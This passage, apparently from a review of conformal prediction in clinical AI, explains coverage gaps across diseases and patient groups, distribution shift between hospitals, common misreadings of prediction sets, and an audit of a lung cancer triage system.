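The human trials can't show how these drawbacks would compare in a clinic. Cresswell and colleagues did not select participants for medical training, and none of the tasks was medical. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, whereas a doctor may wait weeks for the correct diagnosis or never learn it. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that researchers still don't clearly understand how prediction sets affect decisions compared with other ways of showing uncertainty.

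### Choosing what to equalize

Equal accuracy of final decisions is closer to what matters to patients than equal coverage or equal set size. But a hospital can measure it only by testing doctors who use the system, and the result may vary between doctors. A missed melanoma and an unnecessary biopsy also count equally toward accuracy, so a hospital would do better to compare the harm from each kind of error. It should also check whether any group does worse with the sets than without them, because results can be equal across groups and still poor for everyone.

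A group's average coverage can hide differences within the group. In *Tilted Mondrian*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) calibrated separately for men and women on the biographies data, but coverage still differed by as much as 16.1 percentage points between men and women in the same occupation. Adjusting the scores before calibration reduced the largest gap to 9.0 points and added only about 0.01 labels to the average prediction set.

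Comparisons of overall set size can even be misleading about which group gets larger sets for the same disease. Older patients might get larger sets overall because more of them have diseases that are hard to diagnose, even if their sets are smaller than those of younger patients with the same disease. Gao and colleagues found such reversals in all four of their data sets, but most of the strong ones disappeared when they reweighted the groups to make them more comparable.

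*Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) proposes equal coverage across groups among people with the same true outcome, and finds this generally incompatible with equal coverage for whole groups. The two conflict if the prediction sets cover one disease less well than another and the less well covered disease is more common in one of the groups.

Equalizing coverage across more groups can also make prediction sets larger. In one test with 200 cases, *Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups* (2024) reports an average of 3.98 labels per set when the method equalized coverage across every group, compared with 1.76 for pooled calibration. A method that used the data to select which groups to protect averaged 1.87.

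For a dangerous disease, the most defensible policy is probably to set a minimum coverage for every group, then work on the model to shorten the sets for the groups where they are longest. If the sets help a doctor choose among many conditions with similar consequences, the evidence from Cresswell and colleagues gives the hospital more reason to prefer short sets, even if this reduces coverage somewhat.

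### Using race or sex to set the threshold

With per-group calibration, two patients with identical photographs could receive different prediction sets because of their race. Romano and colleagues acknowledge that the law sometimes forbids decision makers from using such attributes, but argue that ignoring them does not prevent discrimination.

Their example comes from criminal justice. Women are typically less likely than men with similar criminal histories to commit a violent crime in future, so a score that ignores sex can overestimate women's risk. In medicine, they say, race often helps predict disease risk and response to drugs, though it may stop being useful once researchers understand the biological causes and can measure them in each patient.

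Liu and colleagues advise against calibrating by demographic group because it tends to increase differences in set size. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses the standard that a person's prediction set should stay the same if their protected attribute were different, which also conflicts with separate thresholds for each group.

A hospital can follow this advice and still record race and sex to check coverage. Without those records, it could not tell whether a single threshold misses the true diagnosis more often in one group than in another.

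## What happens when the patient mix changes

Overall coverage can drop when the mix of patients changes, even if the model, the threshold and the coverage of each disease stay the same. Marginal coverage is an average over diseases, weighted by each disease's share of the population that supplied the calibration cases. Those shares may be different at another clinic, or at the same clinic a few years later.

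The skin clinic's pooled threshold covers 97% of moles and 33% of melanomas, and 9% of its lesions are melanomas. Suppose a second clinic uses the same model and threshold, but 30% of its lesions are melanomas. If each kind of lesion looks the same at both clinics, overall coverage is

first clinic: 0.91 × 97% + 0.09 × 33% ≈ 91%

second clinic: 0.70 × 97% + 0.30 × 33% ≈ 78%.

A given patient would get the same prediction set at either clinic. Each extra percentage point of melanomas lowers overall coverage by 0.64 points, because coverage is 64 points lower for melanomas than for other cases. At a clinic with only 2% melanomas, overall coverage would be about 96%, but coverage for melanoma patients would be no higher.

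Unequal coverage across diseases is therefore a problem even for a hospital that cares only about the average. If the sets covered 90% of moles and 90% of melanomas, overall coverage would be 90% with any mix of the two. Per-class calibration aims for such equal coverage, but the average set size still changes with the mix. In the earlier example, per-class calibration gave both labels to 32 of the 90 moles and all nine melanomas, or 41% of patients. If 30% of patients had melanoma, 55% would get both labels.

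### Label shift and covariate shift

The second clinic is an example of label shift, in which the frequency of each disease changes but patients with a given disease have the same mix of features as before. In covariate shift, the mix of features across all patients changes, but patients with the same features have the same chance of each disease as before. In *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) consider label shift a reasonable assumption in medicine because diseases cause symptoms. For instance, a pandemic makes a disease more common without necessarily changing its symptoms.

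Class-conditional coverage still holds under label shift because the coverage of melanoma depends only on the scores of melanomas. If melanomas at the second clinic look like those at the first, their scores are exchangeable with the calibration scores of melanomas, and the counting argument for per-class calibration still applies.

The argument fails if the disease also starts to look different. With per-class calibration, the first clinic's sets include "melanoma" whenever the predicted probability of melanoma is at least 0.03. If a different camera pushed that probability below 0.03 for a quarter of melanomas, coverage of melanoma would be 75%. Referrals can have a similar effect. A specialist clinic may see more melanomas because family doctors send it suspicious lesions, but its moles will also look more suspicious than average.

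You, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, derive a limit on the resulting error. With a separate threshold for each group and no tied scores, a group's expected coverage at the new site differs from the target by at most

δ + 1/(n + 1),

where n is the group's number of calibration cases and δ is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of its scores at the old and new sites. More calibration cases from the old site reduce the second term but not δ.

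### Tissue slides from other clinics

Mehrtens and colleagues tested both problems on CAMELYON17, a collection of tissue slides from five clinics. They cut the slides into small images and trained five networks to detect tumour tissue in the images from three of the clinics. On new images from those clinics, the networks were 97.6% accurate and the prediction sets met their coverage targets.

Mehrtens and colleagues resampled the test images to change the proportion that contained tumour. Coverage no longer matched the target, although every image came from the original clinics. It also missed the target on images from the other two clinics. The paper plots these results as curves without giving numbers, so it is unclear how far coverage was from the target.

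Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the two new clinics brought coverage back to the target without retraining the networks. However, the calibration and test images came from the same two clinics and probably from many of the same slides, so coverage could be less reliable for a future patient's slide. Recalibrating with a pooled threshold also restores only average coverage. Mehrtens and colleagues note that repeating the process at every new site could be a heavy burden.

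### Weighting by disease frequency

A clinic that knows how common each disease is among its patients can adjust the old calibration set instead of collecting a new one. Podkopaev and Ramdas give each calibration case the weight

w(y) = share of disease y at the new site / share of disease y at the old site.

For the second skin clinic, each mole gets a weight of 0.70/0.909 = 0.77 and each melanoma gets 0.30/0.091 = 3.3. The 99 calibration lesions still have a total weight of 99. Three moles and six melanomas score above the old threshold of 0.80. Their combined weight is 22.1, or 22% of the total, which matches the drop in coverage to 78%.

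The new threshold must leave no more than about 10% of the weight above it. After an allowance for the new patient, at most two of the nine melanomas can score above it, instead of six. Overall coverage at the new clinic is then at least 90%, but this guarantee is still only marginal.

This guarantee requires label shift and exact knowledge of the weights. It also requires every disease at the new site to appear in the old data, because reweighting cannot account for a disease that has no calibration cases.

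If the clinic doesn't know how common each disease is, it can estimate the proportions from unlabelled cases. Suppose that at the first clinic, the model ranks melanoma first for 60% of melanomas and 5% of moles. At the second clinic, it ranks melanoma first for 21.5% of all lesions. If s is the share of melanomas there, 0.60s + 0.05(1 − s) = 0.215, so s is 30%. With estimated weights, the guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples and under some further conditions. In a test by Podkopaev and Ramdas on wine-quality data, estimated weights gave slightly lower coverage than exact ones, but both did better than no weighting.

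### Weighting by patient features

Under covariate shift, the weight instead compares how common a patient's features are at the two sites. Tuwani and Beam (2023), in *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings*, estimated these weights by training a classifier to tell which of two hospitals a patient came from. A patient with an 80% predicted chance of coming from the new hospital gets 16 times the weight of a patient with a 20% chance, because their odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 4. The method needs no diagnoses or outcomes from the new hospital.

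The study tested models moved between pairs of hospitals, using records from eICU, a database of intensive care patients in the United States. The models predicted whether a patient would die, which of eight conditions the patient had, and how many more days they would stay in intensive care. The coverage target was 90%.

| Task | Tests below 90%, unweighted | Tests below 90%, weighted | Average set size or width, unweighted | Average set size or width, weighted |
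|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 63% | 5% | 1.31 labels | 1.64 labels |
| Conditions | 78% | 27% | 4.85 labels | 6.81 labels |
| Remaining stay | 60% | 10% | 7.9 days | 34.0 days |

A single calibration falls below its target almost half the time even without any shift, so the unweighted results are less alarming than they look. But some shortfalls were large, up to 30 percentage points for death and length of stay.

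Tuwani and Beam conclude from the improvement that covariate shift was the main difference between the hospitals, but the wider sets could also explain the improvement. Their classifier distinguished hospitals with an average score of 0.94 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). When two hospitals have so few similar patients, a few calibration cases can receive most of the total weight, which tends to raise the threshold and widen the sets. Sets that large can reach 90% coverage even if the assumption behind the weights is wrong. That assumption is also doubtful here, because differences in care can give patients with the same records different risks at different hospitals.

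Tuwani and Beam also measured coverage for six ethnic groups. Unweighted sets reached the target for one group when predicting death, and for none when predicting conditions or length of stay. Weighted sets reached it for five groups when predicting death, four when predicting conditions, and none when predicting length of stay. The weights correct only for differences between hospitals as a whole.

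### When hospitals record different measurements

Hospitals also differ in which tests they order and record. Developers often fill in missing values with estimates before prediction. *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* (Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues) shows that marginal coverage still holds after almost any such procedure, but patients with some patterns of missing data can be under-covered.

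A study by You and colleagues examined this in models that predict death in hospital from a patient's first day in intensive care. An earlier abstract by You, Ou and Shi, with the same title, reports that pooled calibration reached 90% coverage overall on GOSSIS, an intensive care data set, but only 82% in a subgroup with few missing measurements. The abstract also gives the largest subgroup gap as 2.8 to 4.4 percentage points, which seems to contradict the 8-point shortfall in that subgroup.

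The two figures probably describe different sets of groups. The full paper uses 106,488 GOSSIS records from 82 hospitals in the eICU database. It first divides patients by whether the hospital recorded one chosen measurement, such as urine output. The larger of the two groups' gaps averaged 2.9 to 4.0 points, depending on the model. The paper then repeats the comparison for each of the 83 to 106 eligible measurements and takes the largest gap, which averaged 8.0 to 11.8 points. Searching so many groups exaggerates the worst result, but each group had at least 775 patients, so chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

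Unequal coverage of deaths and survivors may explain much of the problem. With gradient-boosted trees, pooled calibration covered 97.1% of survivors but only 15.5% of patients who died. If these figures applied in every group, coverage would fall to 82% in a group where 18.5% of patients died, about twice the overall death rate. Doctors tend to order more tests for sicker patients, so a group with few missing measurements could easily have a death rate that high.

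You et al. propose separate thresholds for patients with and without the chosen measurement. This reduced the gap between coverage and the target in those two groups to 1.7–2.6 points, but the largest gap across all the measurements barely changed, at 7.9–11.6 points. Weighting the calibration patients by how often the measurement was missing at the new hospitals did not help the two groups, because it corrects only for their sizes.

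Results also improved less within individual hospitals than in the combined data. For logistic regression, the gap fell by 0.45 points within hospitals, compared with 1.9 points in the combined data. For gradient-boosted trees, the average gap within hospitals grew slightly, though this could be due to chance. Errors at different hospitals can cancel when their data are combined. In a constructed example, one group has 80% coverage at the first hospital and 100% at the second, and the other group has the reverse. Both groups have exactly 90% coverage overall, but neither has 90% coverage at either hospital.

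In MIMIC-IV, You and colleagues also report that separate thresholds reduced gaps of 5.8–8.3 points to 2.9–5.2. These data come from six care units in a single hospital, so they are weak evidence about moving a model between hospitals.

### Class coverage on unfamiliar images

In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) studied three families of image–text models, which classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. They set a 90% coverage target, calibrated the models on ImageNet photographs, and tested them on sketches of the same 1,000 classes.

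Overall coverage was about 86% for all three families, but the worst-covered class had zero coverage. Between 10% and 12% of classes had coverage below 70%, which would happen to almost no class by chance if its true coverage were 90%. The table gives results for the CLIP family.

| Calibration method | Data from sketches | Overall coverage | Worst class | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
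| Pooled | none | 86.2% | 0% | 26.7 |
| Per-class | none | 87.3% | 0% | 45.3 |
| Score realignment (Conf-OT) | unlabelled | 89.8% | 0% | 27.9 |
| Per-class | labelled | 91.1% | 75% | 39.2 |

Thresholds calibrated on photographs didn't help the worst class because they were almost unrelated to the thresholds the sketches needed. A class's coverage on photographs also barely predicted its coverage on sketches, so a developer could not have used it to identify the classes at risk. Larger models were more accurate, but they had about as many classes with coverage below 70% as smaller models did.

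None of these images were medical, and the change from photographs to sketches is more drastic than most changes of camera. However, Akhtar and Tanveer found a similar problem when they applied the same realignment method to skin images from a new source. With a 95% target, overall coverage averaged 90.3% across four models, but coverage of the worst-covered condition averaged 18.7%, less than half of what it was with ordinary pooled calibration.

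### Why unlabelled cases are not enough

Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove that a method without labelled cases from the new site must sometimes produce larger sets than necessary to guarantee class coverage. This result assumes that features and labels may change together in any way. A method can always guarantee class coverage by listing every label.

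Like the impossibility proof for individual patients, the argument compares two possibilities that fit the available data equally well. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 photographs, of which 100 show obvious melanomas and another 100 show lesions that look like unusual moles. Only the obvious 100 are melanomas at the first possible site, while all 200 are at the second. A method that uses only the photographs must treat both sites the same way. To cover 90% of the melanomas at the second site, it must list "melanoma" for at least 180 of these lesions, including at least 80 of the unusual ones. At the first site, those 80 listings are false alarms that the method didn't need to meet its target.

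More unlabelled photographs don't help, but an assumption such as label shift can, by ruling out one of the two sites.

Labelled cases from the new site remove the ambiguity, though the number required can be large. Han and colleagues give a method that guarantees coverage of all K classes at once with confidence 1 − δ. To get a finite threshold for every class, it needs at least

ln(2K/δ) / −ln(1 − α)

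labelled cases of each. For seven skin conditions, a 90% target and 95% confidence, this is 54 cases per condition. If dermatofibromas were as rare at the new clinic as they are in HAM10K, finding 54 of them would take about 4,700 labelled images on average.

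## How prediction sets produce false confidence in the clinic

A doctor who uses a conformal system sees a list of diagnoses and a percentage, but usually nothing about the patients whose data the developer used to set the threshold. This can give the doctor false confidence that the stated coverage level applies to a particular patient, disease or group, when the developer established it only on average.

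Doctors and developers can place false confidence in prediction sets if they mistakenly believe that a set has a 90% chance of containing the correct label for a particular patient, that a set with one label is certain to be correct, or that a system must be safe because its coverage guarantee holds.

### "90% for this patient"

Patients who ask "Are you sure?" want to know about their own case. In the *Nature Medicine* commentary *Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient*, Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues (2023) argue that tools built for accuracy across a population can't answer this question reliably, because patients differ in how they present and respond to treatment. They propose conformal prediction as a solution and describe its output as "a rigorous assessment of uncertainty for each individual".

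In *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024), the computer scientist Jessica Hullman uses the commentary to illustrate the first of four misconceptions she has found in medical papers. She accepts the motivation for personalised measures but points out that conformal prediction doesn't provide them, because marginal coverage is itself an average over a population. Vovk's 2012 paper, which the commentary cites for personalised measures, contains the impossibility result for individual patients.

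The commentary's main example is a patient with a headache, who gets a shortlist of possible causes that contains the true one with, say, 95% confidence. The shortlist depends on the model's output for that patient, but the 95% is the same for everybody. Replying to a reader, Hullman suggests that people mistake a shortlist built from a patient's data for one that achieves the stated coverage for that patient.

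Two other statements in the commentary by Banerji and colleagues could strengthen the mistaken impression. The first is that the method compares a new patient with similar patients whose outcomes are known, but pooled calibration uses every calibration case, similar or not. The second is that the list will be long if the model is over-confident. This is partly true, because a model that is often confident and wrong has high calibration scores, which raise the threshold for everyone. But a patient about whom the model is confidently wrong can still get a short list, and Kaur and colleagues found that standard sets miss the true label most often in such cases.

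Specialists make the same mistake. In *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, Bellotti and Zhao (2025) imagine a patient whose prediction set at the 95% level is {B, D}, and say that his disease is therefore B or D with 95% probability. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, a study of skin lesions, correctly describes the guarantee as marginal, but in the next sentence says that the method gives an uncertainty bound for each individual.

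A later paper that shares some authors with the commentary is more cautious. *Personalized uncertainty quantification in artificial intelligence* (Chakraborti, Banerji and colleagues, 2025) describes the statistical frameworks needed for rigorous personal assessments as "currently incomplete".

In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman and four colleagues compare the error to the common mistake of taking 95% as the probability that a particular confidence interval contains the true value. They also describe how someone with this belief might use a prediction set. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have disease A, a third have B and a sixth have C, and a new patient's set is {B, C} at the 95% level. A doctor with this belief divides the 95% between B and C according to how common they are, giving 63% to B and 32% to C, and leaves 5% for A.

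The risk of a disease left out of a 95% prediction set can be much higher than 5%. Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients get the set {B, C}, and 30% of those patients have disease A. These misses affect only 3% of all patients, so overall coverage can still be 95%. A doctor who believes the risk of A is 5% may skip a test that a 30% risk would justify.

### "A one-label set is a sure answer"

A prediction set that contains only "mole" looks like a definite diagnosis, but the coverage guarantee doesn't hold specifically for patients with one-label sets, because they are a subgroup. *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction* (Papangelou, Kyriakidis and colleagues, 2025) correctly warns that the guarantee doesn't hold for individual patients or for subgroups. Later in the same discussion, however, it says that a one-label prediction "mathematically guarantees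 a safe decision with high confidence".

Mehrtens and colleagues show how little the guarantee says about them. With two possible diagnoses, a system can reach 90% coverage in very different ways:

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One label, correct | 80% of patients | 0% |
| One label, wrong | 10% | 10% |
| Both labels | 10% | 90% |
| Overall coverage | 90% | 90% |
| Share of one-label sets that are wrong | 11% | 100% |

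All the errors fall on patients with one label. If no sets are empty, then

error rate of one-label sets = overall miss rate / share of patients with one label.

The user chooses a limit for the overall miss rate, but the share of patients who get a one-label set depends on the model and the data. In a two-label task, the error rate among one-label sets can never be lower than the overall miss rate, and it rises as fewer patients get one-label sets.

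In the skin clinic's pooled example, 84 of the 99 calibration lesions have a prediction set containing only "mole", and six of these are melanomas. Melanomas make up 9% of all the lesions and 7% of these 84, so the risk of melanoma is barely lower for lesions with this set. The three lesions whose set contains only "melanoma" are all moles.

With more than two possible diagnoses, a set with several labels can also miss the correct one, so one-label sets may exceed the target coverage. Mehrtens and colleagues found this on HAM10K, the collection of images with seven skin conditions. Overall coverage was almost exactly on target, but it varied considerably with set size, and one-label sets contained the correct diagnosis more often than the target required. The researchers attribute this to the network, whose most confident predictions tend to be its most accurate, and point out that calibration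 does not control how many patients get one label or how often that label is right. A clinic could get the same benefit by selecting the network's most confident predictions.

The error rates reported by Papangelou and colleagues also vary. They classified lymphomas into three subtypes at a 95% target. In the first test, five of 67 one-label sets (7.5%) were wrong. For patients from another study, the figures imply that about 17 of 482 one-label sets (3.5%) were wrong. In their smallest test, they predicted whether patients would respond to a drug for arthritis and Crohn's disease. One of 14 one-label predictions was wrong, which is compatible with a true error rate from under 1% to 34%.

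Developers can check for this problem by measuring coverage separately for each set size, as Angelopoulos and Bates recommend. The check shows how often one-label sets have contained the correct label, but it doesn't let developers choose the error rate for those sets.

### Selective classification

Another method, selective classification, directly controls the error rate of definite answers. The model gives its top diagnosis when it is confident enough and otherwise refers the case to a doctor. Mehrtens and colleagues recommend a version by Angelopoulos and colleagues.

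1. For each calibration case, record the model's highest probability and whether its top diagnosis was correct.
2. For each possible cut-off λ, take the cases whose highest probability is at least λ. Count the errors and compute an upper confidence limit for the error rate.
3. Start with a strict cut-off that still leaves enough cases, and lower it for as long as the confidence limit stays at or below α.
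4. For a new patient, give the top diagnosis only if its probability reaches the final cut-off.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, this ensures that

P(top diagnosis is correct | highest probability ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α.

The condition after the vertical bar restricts the guarantee to patients who receive a definite answer, which the conformal guarantee doesn't do.

The method needs many accepted cases because its guarantee depends on the upper confidence limit of the error rate. If the model is wrong for 10 of 200 accepted cases, the observed error rate is 5% and the 95% upper limit is about 8%. If it is wrong for 1 of 20, the observed rate is still 5%, but the limit is about 22%. A stricter cut-off leaves fewer cases, so it may lower the accuracy that a clinic can guarantee. Mehrtens and colleagues observed this on both the skin and tissue images. On the tissue images,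 10,000 calibration cases allowed higher guaranteed accuracies than 1,000 did.

Selective classification doesn't protect patients with rare diseases either. Its accuracy is an average over all accepted patients, so a system could be right for 93% of them while every error was a missed melanoma. A clinic could limit the share of melanomas among lesions that the model calls moles by applying the procedure only to those lesions. But if melanomas are rare, that share can be small even when the model misses most melanomas.

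### "The guarantee holds, so the system is safe"

People can overestimate a system's safety if they believe its guarantee holds in situations where it doesn't. Hullman describes two misconceptions of this kind. The first is that the conformal score protects against changes in the patient population because it measures how unusual a new patient is. The score measures only how poorly a label fits according to the model. The model can still assign a probability of 0.95 to "mole" for a photograph of a disease absent from its training data, which results in a short prediction set. The second misconception is that newer methods remain valid under any change without further assumptions. Hullman notes that even the least demanding method she knows requires the developer to choose which kinds of change it should handle.

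Papangelou and colleagues come close to this mistake. Their lymphoma predictor had 96.7% coverage on patients from the second study, whose gene expression data differed detectably from the calibration data. They conclude that this proves the predictor can generalise to data with different distributions. One successful test is encouraging, but it can't prove that coverage will hold at another hospital.

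Kladny and colleagues warn that the guarantee can also give hospitals "an unwarranted sense of safety". It holds for calibration sets of any size, so hospitals may conclude that a very small one is good enough.

Even when coverage is on target, a system can be dangerous if the errors it counts are not the ones that harm patients.

### An audit of lung cancer triage

Li and colleagues examined this problem in a triage system based on prediction sets. The system predicts whether a patient with lung cancer will die within 24 months. If the set contains only "survival", the system releases the patient without human review. If it contains only "death", the system flags the patient for urgent attention. If it contains both labels or neither, a doctor reviews the case. Flagged patients also count as reviewed because they take up a doctor's time.

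The models came from a cohort of 420 patients, 59.8% of whom died within 24 months. Li and colleagues applied them to a second cohort of 123 patients, of whom 28 (22.8%) died. They divided this cohort at random into three separate groups: 31 patients to correct the predicted risks, 31 to calibrate the sets and 61 to test the resulting decisions. They repeated this 200 times and averaged the results.

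The correction lowers the predicted risks to match the lower death rate. It adds a constant b to the log-odds of each risk p,

log(p / (1 − p)) + b,

and chooses b so that the average predicted risk equals the death rate among the first 31 patients. With b = −1.6, for example, a predicted risk of 60% becomes 23%. This seems a sensible repair, and it preserves the order of the patients from lowest to highest risk.

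The correction does change the sets under pooled calibration, however. The score for "death" is 1 minus the predicted risk, so in this example it rises from 0.40 to 0.77, while the score for "survival" falls from 0.60 to 0.23. Survivors supply most of the calibration scores, so they largely determine the threshold. After the correction, "death" drops out of many sets, including those of some patients who will die. Per-class calibration gives the same sets with or without the correction, because it depends only on the order of scores within each class.

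The table shows results at a 90% coverage target. The clinical model and the radiomics model, which uses measurements computed from scans, are separate systems.

| Model | Calibration | Patients sent to review | Patients who died, released without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | Pooled, uncorrected | 100% | 0% |
| Clinical | Pooled, corrected | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| Clinical | Per-class | 95.6% | 1.7% |
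| Radiomics | Pooled, uncorrected | 47.8% | 41.1% |
| Radiomics | Pooled, corrected | 47.8% | 41.0% |
| Radiomics | Per-class | 98.0% | 1.9% |

The correction cut the clinical model's review workload by more than half and lowered overall coverage only slightly, from 91.7% to 91.0%. It appears to be a success by these usual measures, but the system now released 39% of the patients who died. In a typical test group of 61 patients, it would release about 35, five of whom would die within 24 months.

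Overall coverage stayed almost the same because one kind of error replaced another. Before the correction, the sets contained "death" for every patient who died, so all the misses were survivors whose sets left out "survival". Afterwards, coverage was 61.0% for patients who died, which implies that it was nearly 100% for survivors and that almost all the misses were deaths. Overall coverage counts an unnecessary review and an unattended death equally. A 90% marginal guarantee allows coverage as low as 56.1% for a group of this size, so 61.0% is close to the worst case.

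The correction contributed to unsafe releases, but pooled calibration combined with a weak model was enough to cause them on its own. Li and colleagues treat the radiomics model as a control because the correction hardly affected it, yet even without the correction, this model released 41% of the patients who died.

Per-class calibration prevented most of these releases by sending nearly everyone to review. The 31 calibration patients included about seven deaths on average. In 77% of random splits, there were too few deaths to set a finite threshold, so every prediction set included "death" and the system could release nobody. When Li and colleagues used 55 patients for calibration, this happened in only 4% of splits, but the clinical model still sent 84.5% of patients to review and released 6.7% of those who died. Scarce calibration data therefore explain only part of the review workload.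 Much of the rest is probably due to the model's limited ability to separate deaths from survivals, since its ranking score was 0.689, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A method designed for label shift did not solve the problem. It sent every patient to review with the clinical model, but with the radiomics model it sent only 8% and released 84.5% of the patients who died. Li and colleagues had not assumed that label shift was the only difference between the cohorts, and they use this result to show how much the method's results depend on that assumption.

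The audit has limits. It is retrospective, and the system released no real patients. All 200 splits reuse the same 123 people, so they show how much the results depend on how the data are divided and are not 200 independent tests. The results varied widely, and in the worst 5% of splits the corrected clinical system released at least 77% of the patients who died. Li and colleagues excluded 67 of the original 211 patients because their data were incomplete and another 21 because their follow-up ended before 24 months. The correction also requires outcomes that a hospital would have to wait two years to observe. A doctor would be very unlikely to stop reviewing a lung cancer patient just because a model predicted survival for two years, so the percentages are poor estimates of harm in practice. The audit does show that a triage system can meet its coverage target and reduce workload by releasing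 the patients who most need review.

### What studies of clinicians have measured

The harm from leaving a diagnosis out of a prediction set depends on how doctors use the set. Lu and colleagues, who interviewed clinicians, write that doctors might use a set to rule out a dangerous condition that would make a treatment risky, or to rule one in when deciding who should stay in hospital. Under-coverage is most dangerous when doctors use sets to rule conditions out, because they may take a missing label as evidence that the patient doesn't have the disease.

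People also differ in when they consult the set. According to *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, some participants in an image-labelling study made their own judgement and then checked whether the set contained it. Others read the set before looking closely at the image. If the set omits the true diagnosis, a doctor who makes a judgement first may abandon the correct answer, and one who reads the set first may never consider that diagnosis.

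Early medical research on conformal prediction paid little attention to these questions. *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences* (Vazquez and Facelli, 2022) found 14 papers on clinical applications, most written without input from practising clinicians.

The most direct evidence comes from *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation* (Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 62 cardiologists advice on electrocardiograms, either as a single diagnosis or as a set, and measured the accuracy of their interpretations. Sets improved accuracy, particularly for complex cases (by 0.53 standard deviations) and for cardiologists with less than ten years' experience (by 0.67). The researchers simulated the system's output, a method known as a "Wizard of Oz" study. The results support giving doctors sets instead of single answers, but the study did not measure how a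 real predictor's misses would affect patients with rare diseases.

*Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets for images of cervical cells with the labels that several experts gave each image. The sets reliably contained the true class but often included classes that the experts considered unlikely. A doctor could therefore be wrong to treat every label in a set as a serious possibility, and might waste time on unnecessary tests.

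*On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025) measured the effect of wrong advice from a system that gave ordinary predictions rather than prediction sets. In the experiment, 259 clinicians were asked to diagnose and treat hospital patients. Their accuracy was 66% without AI (confidence interval 56% to 75%) and 56% when they saw inaccurate AI predictions (46% to 66%). It recovered when the system withheld those predictions. The intervals overlap, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that some clinicians follow bad advice when they would have done better alone.

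Researchers have also studied this kind of harm outside the clinic. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) cites work by Straitouri and colleagues on counterfactual harm, which occurs when a person answers wrongly with a prediction set but would have answered correctly without it. Cresswell and colleagues also compared people with and without sets in online experiments on non-medical tasks.

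None of these studies tests whether under-coverage of a disease or patient group harms patients. A trial could test this by giving clinicians real prediction sets, including enough cases from an under-covered disease, and comparing their decisions for those patients with and without the sets. For now, the evidence for harm consists of measured coverage failures, plausible accounts of how doctors use lists, and experiments with other kinds of AI advice.

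### Whether these failures belong to conformal prediction as a whole

The fourth misconception Hullman describes is that conformal prediction can provide only marginal coverage. She writes that some critics consider prediction sets unreliable for subsets of patients or when the population changes. She warns against dismissing all conformal methods because of the limits of the simplest ones. Developers can also choose methods with guarantees for each class or group, or for specified kinds of population change.

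She doesn't name these critics, but the abstract by Mehrtens and colleagues fits her description. In it, they call conformal predictions "not reliable for subsets of the data" and don't mention other versions. They acknowledge other versions in the body of the paper, but object that hospitals may be unable to collect the extra calibration data.

The lung cancer audit suggests that Hullman and Mehrtens and colleagues are both right, the former about what methods can guarantee and the latter about what is practical at many hospitals. Per-class calibration prevented under-coverage of the patients who died, but there were so few deaths to calibrate on that the system became almost useless. A large dermatology centre with hundreds of melanomas on file would have much less reason to accept pooled calibration.

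Her reply also doesn't cover all the failures described here. No version of the method makes the claim "90% for this patient" true in general. Class-conditional coverage doesn't make one-label sets reliable either. In the skin clinic's per-class example, all eight lesions that get the set "melanoma" alone are moles.

### What an honest statement would say

Kladny and colleagues call for reporting practices that make clear what users can and can't expect from a conformal predictor. A useful statement would go beyond "90% guaranteed" and specify the population over which the guarantee averages, the number of calibration cases, and the coverage measured for each important disease and group, with the number of patients each figure is based on. If doctors will see one-label sets, it should include how often those were wrong. It should also list the conclusions that the sets can't support.

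Suppose the skin clinic tests its pooled threshold on 400 new lesions, of which 364 are moles and 36 are melanomas. It could then tell its doctors:

> We set the threshold for these lists using 99 lesions from this clinic. The method guarantees that lists contain the correct diagnosis at least 90% of the time, on average over patients like ours and over the calibration samples we might have drawn. The 90% is not the probability that your patient's list contains the correct diagnosis. In a test on 400 other lesions from this clinic, the lists contained the correct diagnosis for 97% of moles but only 33% of melanomas (12 of 36; 95% confidence interval 19% to 51%). Of the 339 lesions listed only as "mole", 24 were melanomas, so a list that omits melanoma does not rule it out. We have not tested the lists at other clinics or with other cameras, and we have too few patients with dark skin to report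 their coverage.
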